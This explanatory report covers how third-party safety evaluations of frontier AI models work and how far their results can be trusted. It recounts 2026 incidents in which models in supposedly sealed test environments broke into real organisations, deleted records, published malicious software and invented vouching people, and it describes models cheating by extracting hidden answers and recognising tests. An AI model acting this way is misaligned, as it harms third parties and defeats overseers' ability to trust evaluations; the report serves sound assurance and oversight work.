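# Verifying Third-Party Safety Evaluations of Frontier AI Models Before Release

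## Who vouches for what before a frontier model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. Before releasing a new model, these companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving its users. They give part of this testing to external evaluators, also called third-party evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer that test models or review the developer's safety practices.

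A third-party evaluation produces many statements that someone must either check or take on trust. The evaluator tells the developer that its test machines cannot reach the internet. The developer tells the evaluator that the model being tested is the one it plans to release. Both tell the public what the tests found. Anyone who acts on one of these statements is a relying party, including developers, regulators, customers and people who read the news.

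### From internal tests to the decision

The developer's own staff assess the model first. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages. In the first, the capability assessment, staff check whether the model crosses a threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, the developer moves to the second stage, in which it adds safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring), tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

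Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a repeated cycle of tests, fixes and further tests in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the big developers combine automated tests with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards, and that most of this work stays in-house.

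Outsiders can join at either stage, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three jobs they do. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to the model, often to an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training, which may differ from the one the public gets). In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer did its own testing. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because it had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat that. Reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results and recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it turned down the rest. In expert probing, specialists test the model with scenarios of their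 own. For GPT-5, biology specialists did this on a version that answers any request and scored how much it would help a novice.

Outsiders can vouch for different things depending on their role in the evaluation. A methodology reviewer who never ran the model can vouch for a test's design but not its execution. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test is run.

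Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

The developer then writes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that it publishes with the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, covers how often the model complies with requests for content that company policy forbids. System cards often summarise the external findings too, though NPR found that they can give little detail on how testers reached their results. Some evaluators publish fuller reports on their own websites.

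The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI describes outside findings as additional evidence alongside its own, which is fair because they inform the decision but do not bind it.

### Who the evaluators are

The field is tiny. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide when he spoke to NPR.

Some third-party testers are government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both among the testers it had worked with. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

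Nonprofits and research groups also evaluate frontier models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its signature measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists tests of strategic deception and sabotage for GPT-5.6 Sol, a summer 2026 model from OpenAI. SecureBio, another nonprofit, covers biology.

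The remaining evaluators are commercial firms. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, assessed GPT-5. The consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026, meaning its evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and the payment never depends on the result. Some decline, including METR, which takes no payment for evaluations but accepts free access and computing credits, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

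### Evaluation, verification, audit, attestation, accreditation

People in AI use these five words loosely, and mistaking one for another often gives false reassurance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, gives older industries settled definitions for most of them. To see how they differ, suppose a developer has published a rule against releasing any model that breaks into a certain simulated company network in more than 5 of 100 attempts.

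An evaluator who runs the model against the network 100 times and counts three break-ins has done an evaluation, meaning a particular test or measurement. ISO/IEC calls this "testing", which it defines as the determination of a characteristic according to a procedure. OpenAI uses "evaluation" for the single test and "assessment" for the broader judgment that people base on scores, documents and interviews. The evaluation here produces one number, which applies to one version of the model in one set-up.

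To verify the result, someone else opens the logs and recounts the break-ins. They also compare the digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model about to be released. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and it changes if the files do. ISO/IEC defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness through the provision of objective evidence", and for AI the important part is that the evidence does not depend on the word of whoever made the claim. Verification can establish that three was the true count without establishing whether the simulated network was a good test.

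An audit is wider in scope, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own rule, including whether it ran the tests on the right model and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results. The auditor then reports a conclusion. The evidence behind it can be limited or extensive, so some researchers want to grade audits by "AI Assurance Levels". ISO/IEC adds that the requirements must exist before the audit starts. This is a problem for frontier AI because technical standards for these capability tests are lacking, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. An auditor may therefore have little to audit against besides rules the developer wrote for itself.

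Next, the developer's head of safety signs a statement that the model stayed under the limit and that the tested version is the released one. This is an attestation, a formal statement that may be false but for which a responsible party can be held to account. ISO/IEC defines the term more narrowly, requiring a prior decision that someone has demonstrated the point. Under its standard, an attestation is not by itself a legal guarantee.

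Accreditation covers the evaluator, not the model. An authoritative body examines the organisation that ran the 100 attempts and recognises it as competent, impartial and consistent at that kind of test, but an accredited evaluator can still test the wrong checkpoint.

The same standard defines "third party" more strictly than everyday usage does. A third party must be independent of the product's provider and have no interest in the product as a user. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls counts as a first party, even if the two are formally separate companies. It is arguable whether an evaluator qualifies as a third party if it needs the developer's permission to publish.

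### Three directions of reliance

Developers and evaluators rely on each other, and the public relies on both. An informal assurance is a claim made in conversation, by message or through a shared assumption, with no signed document or evidence to support it. The table compares it with the two stronger forms.

| Who relies on what | Informal assurance | Written attestation | Verified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
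| The developer relies on the evaluator's word about its test environment and procedures | An engineer at the evaluator writes in a chat that the test machines cannot reach the internet | The evaluator signs a description of the network settings, with a date and a responsible person | The developer's staff try to reach outside addresses from the test machines, fail, and keep the logs |
| The developer and the public rely on the evaluator's findings about the model | The evaluator mentions on a call that nothing alarming turned up | The evaluator signs a report that states the claim, the version tested and the limits of the test | A second team reruns the key tests, or rereads the transcripts, and reaches the same answer |
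| The evaluator relies on the developer's word about what it received to test | A developer's employee says the checkpoint is more or less the release version | A named officer signs a statement about the checkpoint, its training and its safeguards | The evaluator compares the fingerprints of the tested and released models and inspects the training records |

Safety evaluations depend on trust in the test environment. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities, which leaves the environment with a larger role in containing it. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which their configurations and controls let models act beyond the intended boundaries (OpenAI, 2026).

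A headline finding can depend on a judgment that readers don't see. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these numbers robust. A relying party who heard only "about eleven hours" would have missed most of what METR had learned. This case helps show why OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to report the claim under test, the exact system, the budget and the checks for cheating.

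An evaluator also depends on facts that only the developer has. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers raised its confidence that its results were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave updated answers to a similar questionnaire and told METR about internal incidents. METR was somewhat reassured by this and by OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR warned that later models might simply get better at evading the monitors, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

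Apollo Research's terms for its work inside OpenAI distinguish unusually clearly between attested and verified claims. Under the terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so.

A member of the public who relies on an evaluator's finding also relies, usually without knowing it, on what the developer told the evaluator. If the developer provided the wrong checkpoint, even a careful report will describe a different model from the one released.

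### From pilots to contracts

External testing before release began as a favour between people who knew each other's work. In early 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a task) and did not have access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to the tests.

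Outsiders nevertheless began to call METR an auditor. METR objected in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which was online by May 2024. It wrote that its work on GPT-4 and Claude had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits. METR said it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and that there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect deployment.

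The pilots then became routine. METR's list has twelve entries for evaluations in partnership with a developer, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Access also improved. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that for o3, a 2025 model, it had given assessors the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. That autumn, Anthropic let METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). From early 2026, METR's work was no longer always tied to launches. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models.

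Contract terms also became more formal, and they favoured the developer. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts, which require assessors to get written approval before they publish and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In June 2026, three years after the first pilots, METR explained how this worked for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite the formal contract, it relied on an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would review its work for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It also said that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

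At the end of September, six technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI had already announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it did not name a partner or set access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these groups may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

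That is far more than the testers of GPT-4 had. It also means many more claims to check, and the field has too little time and expertise to check them all. Some claims matter much less than others. The questions to settle are which claims someone must verify before a release relies on them, who should verify them, and how thoroughly.

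## The 2026 incidents in evaluation environments assumed to be sealed

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations from test environments that Anthropic believed were offline. Irregular, the security firm that also assessed GPT-5, had built the environments. Neither company had properly checked whether they could reach the internet, which is one of the easier things to verify because someone can try to connect.

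The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without the public versions' filters and monitoring, so the environment had to contain them. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open.

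### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic began reviewing its own records only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents across six runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three at first. The other two had not noticed anything.

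In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had wanted to disclose quickly and had left the first search to an AI agent. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

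The table draws on both of Anthropic's accounts and, for the January case, on SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

| Model | Runs | What happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and viewed one person's personal information | August |
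| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a real company's database, downloaded user data and deleted records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application, then stopped | July |

Anthropic revised both its count of the incidents and its account of the models' behaviour. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By then it had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that it was on the real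 internet became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic said in July that its newest model, the internal one, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. In most of the reruns, however, the same model carried on. Anthropic had warned in July that details might change, and it published the corrections itself, but anyone who relied on the first post had the wrong number of incidents and too favourable a view of the models for about six weeks.

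### What Anthropic and Irregular had agreed about isolation

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its partner for the open connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same explanation in a correction. But Anthropic also called the cause a misconfiguration, and said neither company knew about it before the July review.

These words can describe different failures. Irregular may have connected the machines to make the test realistic, while Anthropic assumed they were offline. Or both companies may have wanted a sealed environment, and someone got a setting wrong. A connection test would have caught both failures, while a written specification could have prevented only the first.

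Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, does not settle which it was. The firm wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and also argued that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test because real attackers use the internet.

Neither Anthropic's July post nor Irregular's account cites a contract clause, a network specification or a signed statement that the machines were offline. Neither company said which of them was supposed to check this. Such a document may exist, but the only earlier statement about isolation that Anthropic describes is the line in its prompts, which it wrote for the model, not for Irregular. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the old process was unclear. On the public evidence, Anthropic had at most an informal assurance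 that the machines were offline, and perhaps only an unstated assumption.

Anthropic wrote in July that it and Irregular could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the runs and read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Speed probably contributed, since Irregular describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for work that involves thousands of simulations.

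Irregular also stressed that the incidents were rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, although those runs were not limited to Irregular's tests. Both figures count only runs in which a model attacked someone, so they are weak evidence of how often the connection was open. If a machine was online in every run of a scenario, the assurance was false in every run, even though the models seldom used the connection to attack anyone.

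### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular tests models for several developers. On 29 July it told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's exercises. One had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, as in the Opus 4.7 case. Irregular says it normally checks whether an invented company name is already in use but missed this one because the site was not widely known.

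On 4 August, a week after learning that Irregular's test environment was not as described, OpenAI said publicly that the issues were no longer active and that the environment had new safeguards. It attributed both claims to Irregular and did not mention any check of its own.

Meta confirmed its own case that week. It told reporters that a misconfiguration by the evaluator, Irregular, had inadvertently given one of its models internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the internal systems of the company it broke into. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how well Meta contained its models, how quickly it could detect trouble and how it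 authorised weaker safeguards during tests. Those are fair questions, because a developer that lowers a model's safeguards for a test has its own reason to find out where the test will run.

Irregular would not tell reporters how many customers the problem had affected, Martin reported on 7 August in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). A spokesperson described the three known cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In an account published later that month, Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July post, which states that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several compromises sound like one incident, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally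 let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

Google's case became public only in the autumn. According to a news item that Willison (2026) quotes, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular had written in August that it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". It either did not yet know about Google's case or did not count Google among those customers, so its August account did not cover every developer affected.

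### METR's investigation

METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets it talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

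No findings from METR's investigation of the incidents appear to be public yet. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the investigation. Nearly everything known so far about what happened comes from the two companies whose checks failed.

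METR also had to check whether agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations. In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of this, and it promised more detail. The result is mildly reassuring, but a more thorough scan would be much more so, because Anthropic's initial scan had also been incomplete.

### The UK institute's deliberately open test

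In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in an environment it had deliberately connected to the internet so that models could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

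A check on isolation would not have helped here, because the untested assumption was that the models would use the internet for tools and leave strangers alone. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

The institute detected its incident much sooner than Anthropic, which found its own January incident about seven months late. The actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring was general-purpose and detected the activity only after the fact, but it covered network traffic, which a model's self-reports cannot alter.

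The institute has since decided to stop granting internet access by default and to require staff to justify it each time. It is also adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and intends to have METR review the incident.

### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. A commitment to check something doesn't show that the check was done, which can be confirmed only when someone sees the result.

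The first practice is isolation, which means that by default a test environment should have no connection except to the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to break out, under close supervision and with the internet off, before the real runs begin. Both checks produce evidence. A connection test would very likely have exposed the fault in Irregular's environments. Breakout attempts are weaker evidence, since a failed attempt shows only that one model did not find a way out in the time it had. The partner keeps the evidence from both checks, and in the post Anthropic does not ask for the logs. If Anthropic receives only a message that the check went fine, it has a more specific assurance than before, but it is still relying on the partner's word.

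Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look for another one. A worked solution that anyone can rerun could be strong proof. This check would not have prevented every incident. SC Media reports that in the January case the model broke its own target partway through and tried eight times to quit the exercise without success. That task may well have passed a check beforehand. The UK institute found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to think there was no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

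A third practice is to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). This change is sensible because the old wording presented Anthropic's unchecked belief to the model as fact. Anyone can confirm compliance with this practice by reading the prompt, but that doesn't show whether the model will obey it. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In the UK test, by contrast, some agents went beyond the networks in scope, even though the prompt listed those networks and named several systems that were out of scope, according to OpenAI. The prompt had not told the agents how they could use the internet.

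The last practice is to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and to alert a human and end the run if the model leaves its scope. Of the four practices, this comes closest to replacing trust with evidence, because it keeps testing the isolation claim while the model is working. Its effectiveness depends heavily on what the monitor reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Irregular points out that hacking tests are hard to monitor because nearly everything a model does in one looks suspicious. This is less of a problem for network traffic, since any outside connection from an environment that is supposed to be offline is a fault, whatever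 the model intended.

For tests that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether runs that go out of scope can be reliably detected and stopped. This is the only part of the practices in which the developer takes part in the check. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by November the company had paused many of its evaluations that give models internet access and had added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still required it.

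Anthropic names nobody who confirms that partners comply with the other practices. In July it promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. By September it described the practices as requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which is firmer than asking them to commit. But the August post that sets out the practices mentions no inspections, records that partners must hand over, or penalties for skipping a check. External cyber tests have already resumed on these terms. Anthropic could check for itself whether the environment is isolated by running the connection test on the partner's machines before each evaluation.

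## How much a clean test result proves

A model with a serious flaw can get through a safety evaluation without doing anything dangerous, even if the test environment was sealed and the evaluator ran every test it described. How much a clean result should reassure a relying party depends on how many times the evaluator tested the model, how likely the evaluator was to notice a flaw, and whether the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

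### Zero failures in n runs

Say that a model fails at a fixed rate p, where a failure might mean sabotaging a user's code. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

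After 300 test runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, or about 1 in 100. After 3,000 such runs, it is 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000.

Even these rates would produce many failures once the public starts using the model. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.99% means about 9,900 failures, and a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000. An evaluator would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one failure per million uses. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the evaluator can't tell that from the clean runs. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure and a 74% chance of completing 3,000, yet it would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

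Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that the company reran 9,000 randomly chosen staff requests to its coding tool with the new model and flagged no sabotage. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the sabotage rate is about 1 in 3,000. This bound applies to requests like those of Anthropic's own staff, so it is more relevant to whether a model might sabotage its developer than to public use. It also assumes that Anthropic's checks would flag every case. If they caught only 60% of cases, the bound would rise to about 1 in 1,800.

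The bound on the failure rate also depends heavily on whether the runs are independent. If an evaluator repeats 10 scenarios 30 times each, and the model always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, the 300 runs provide only 10 independent observations. The bound is then 26%, not 1%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more out of a small sample. According to the paper, test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries to the riskiest query in a much larger set. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful,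 but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones real users will send.

None of this arithmetic applies to red-teaming, because someone who looks for the worst case isn't drawing a random sample. OpenAI now gives AI agents large computing budgets to search for failures in its models. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that the results depend on the agents' access and resources and don't show how common a failure is in real use. A search that finds no failures can still be good evidence, but only to the extent that the searcher was good at finding them.

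### What a pass does to a prior suspicion

Counting test runs works for behaviour that occurs at random. Other flaws are either present or absent, such as a safeguard that a particular trick always defeats. For these, it is more useful to calculate how much a pass should lower any earlier suspicion that the flaw exists.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, of which 200 have a serious flaw, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These numbers and the detection rates in the table are hypothetical.

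| Tests passed | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passing model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One evaluator who catches 60% of flaws | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| One evaluator who catches 90% of flaws | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Two independent evaluators who each catch 60% | 32 | 722 | 4.2% |
| Two 60% evaluators with the same blind spots and false alarms | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |

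A pass from the evaluator who catches the flaw 60% of the time roughly halves the probability that a model has it, but nearly one in ten of the models that pass are still flawed. Replacing that evaluator with one who catches the flaw 90% of the time helps more than adding a second, independent evaluator with a 60% detection rate. This is a reason to put money and access into better tests before adding more testers.

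The starting suspicion also matters. Someone whose suspicion began at 50% would still be at about 30% after a pass from the 60% evaluator. So two people can accept everything in a report and still reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

People most easily forget the last row. If the second evaluator misses the same 80 flawed models as the first, its pass adds no evidence, even if the two organisations are formally independent. Evaluators can miss the same flaws because they use the same public benchmarks, receive the same early checkpoint, or test a model that detects every test they run.

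Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.6. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research, and Anthropic's own investigations largely agreed. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But UK AISI warned that the model might behave differently because it recognised the tests, and Apollo saw the model recognise tests so often that it declined to give a formal assessment. According to the summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

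### The wrong version, too little effort, too little time

Both calculations assume that the evaluator tested the released model, not an earlier checkpoint. Further training can change a model's behaviour for better or worse. For example, Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate details from a well-known fictional research scenario, but did so much less often in the final version. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, so its later confirmation that the conclusions appeared to hold for the final model is valuable.

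In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues call their pre-release model "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" so that readers won't mistake it for the released one. Even if the tested and released models match exactly, the released one can change later. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends testing again when a developer adds tools such as web search or lets users train the model further.

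Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If a tester gives a model one simple prompt to plan a cyberattack and gets a poor plan, the model may be incapable or the tester may have asked badly. A determined attacker would rewrite the prompt, connect the model to hacking software, retrain it on examples or break its safeguards. UK AISI used all these methods in its early work but wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

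Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is, if the tester tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for scoring. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, warns against both overestimating and underestimating capability. It asks evaluators to record each change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This is tedious, but it lets a reader see whether the evaluator stopped because the model had reached its limit or because time ran out.

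Evaluators often run short of time. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. UK AISI had three working days for its sabotage tests on Opus 4.6. Under the institute's early scheme, a few days is enough for light automated tests, which it describes as having low accuracy, while deep testing with experts can take several weeks. In the table's terms, a rushed evaluator has a lower detection rate, so a pass from it is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

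### Tests unlike real use, and models that notice

An evaluator can test the right model thoroughly and still learn little about how it behaves in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. UK AISI found early on that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a weak score in one area doesn't show that the model is safe in the others.

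Models can also tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Questions that elicited this ability well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

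A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was the test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for the word "test" would have concluded that models were becoming less aware of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal signals of each of the six models they studied.

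It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from experiments that alter a model's internals. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research describes how Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. With certain features suppressed, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a study by UK AISI and the research company Goodfire in which open-weight models looked safer when they said they were being tested.

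By contrast, *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports an experiment on eight open-weight models and four benchmarks. Researchers inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning, or removed them, and the answers changed little. The experiment covers more models and tasks than most of the opposing evidence. But it tests only what happens when a model writes down the thought that it is being tested, which Opus 4.6 seldom did.

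OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether models heed warnings. When the models guessed this correctly, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it measured whether they resist malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did.

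A model that recognises a test may look safer or less safe than it is, depending on what it infers the tester wants. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately, and they studied only six models, all from one company. Still, their finding is a reason to avoid a simple correction, such as marking down every clean result by a fixed amount.

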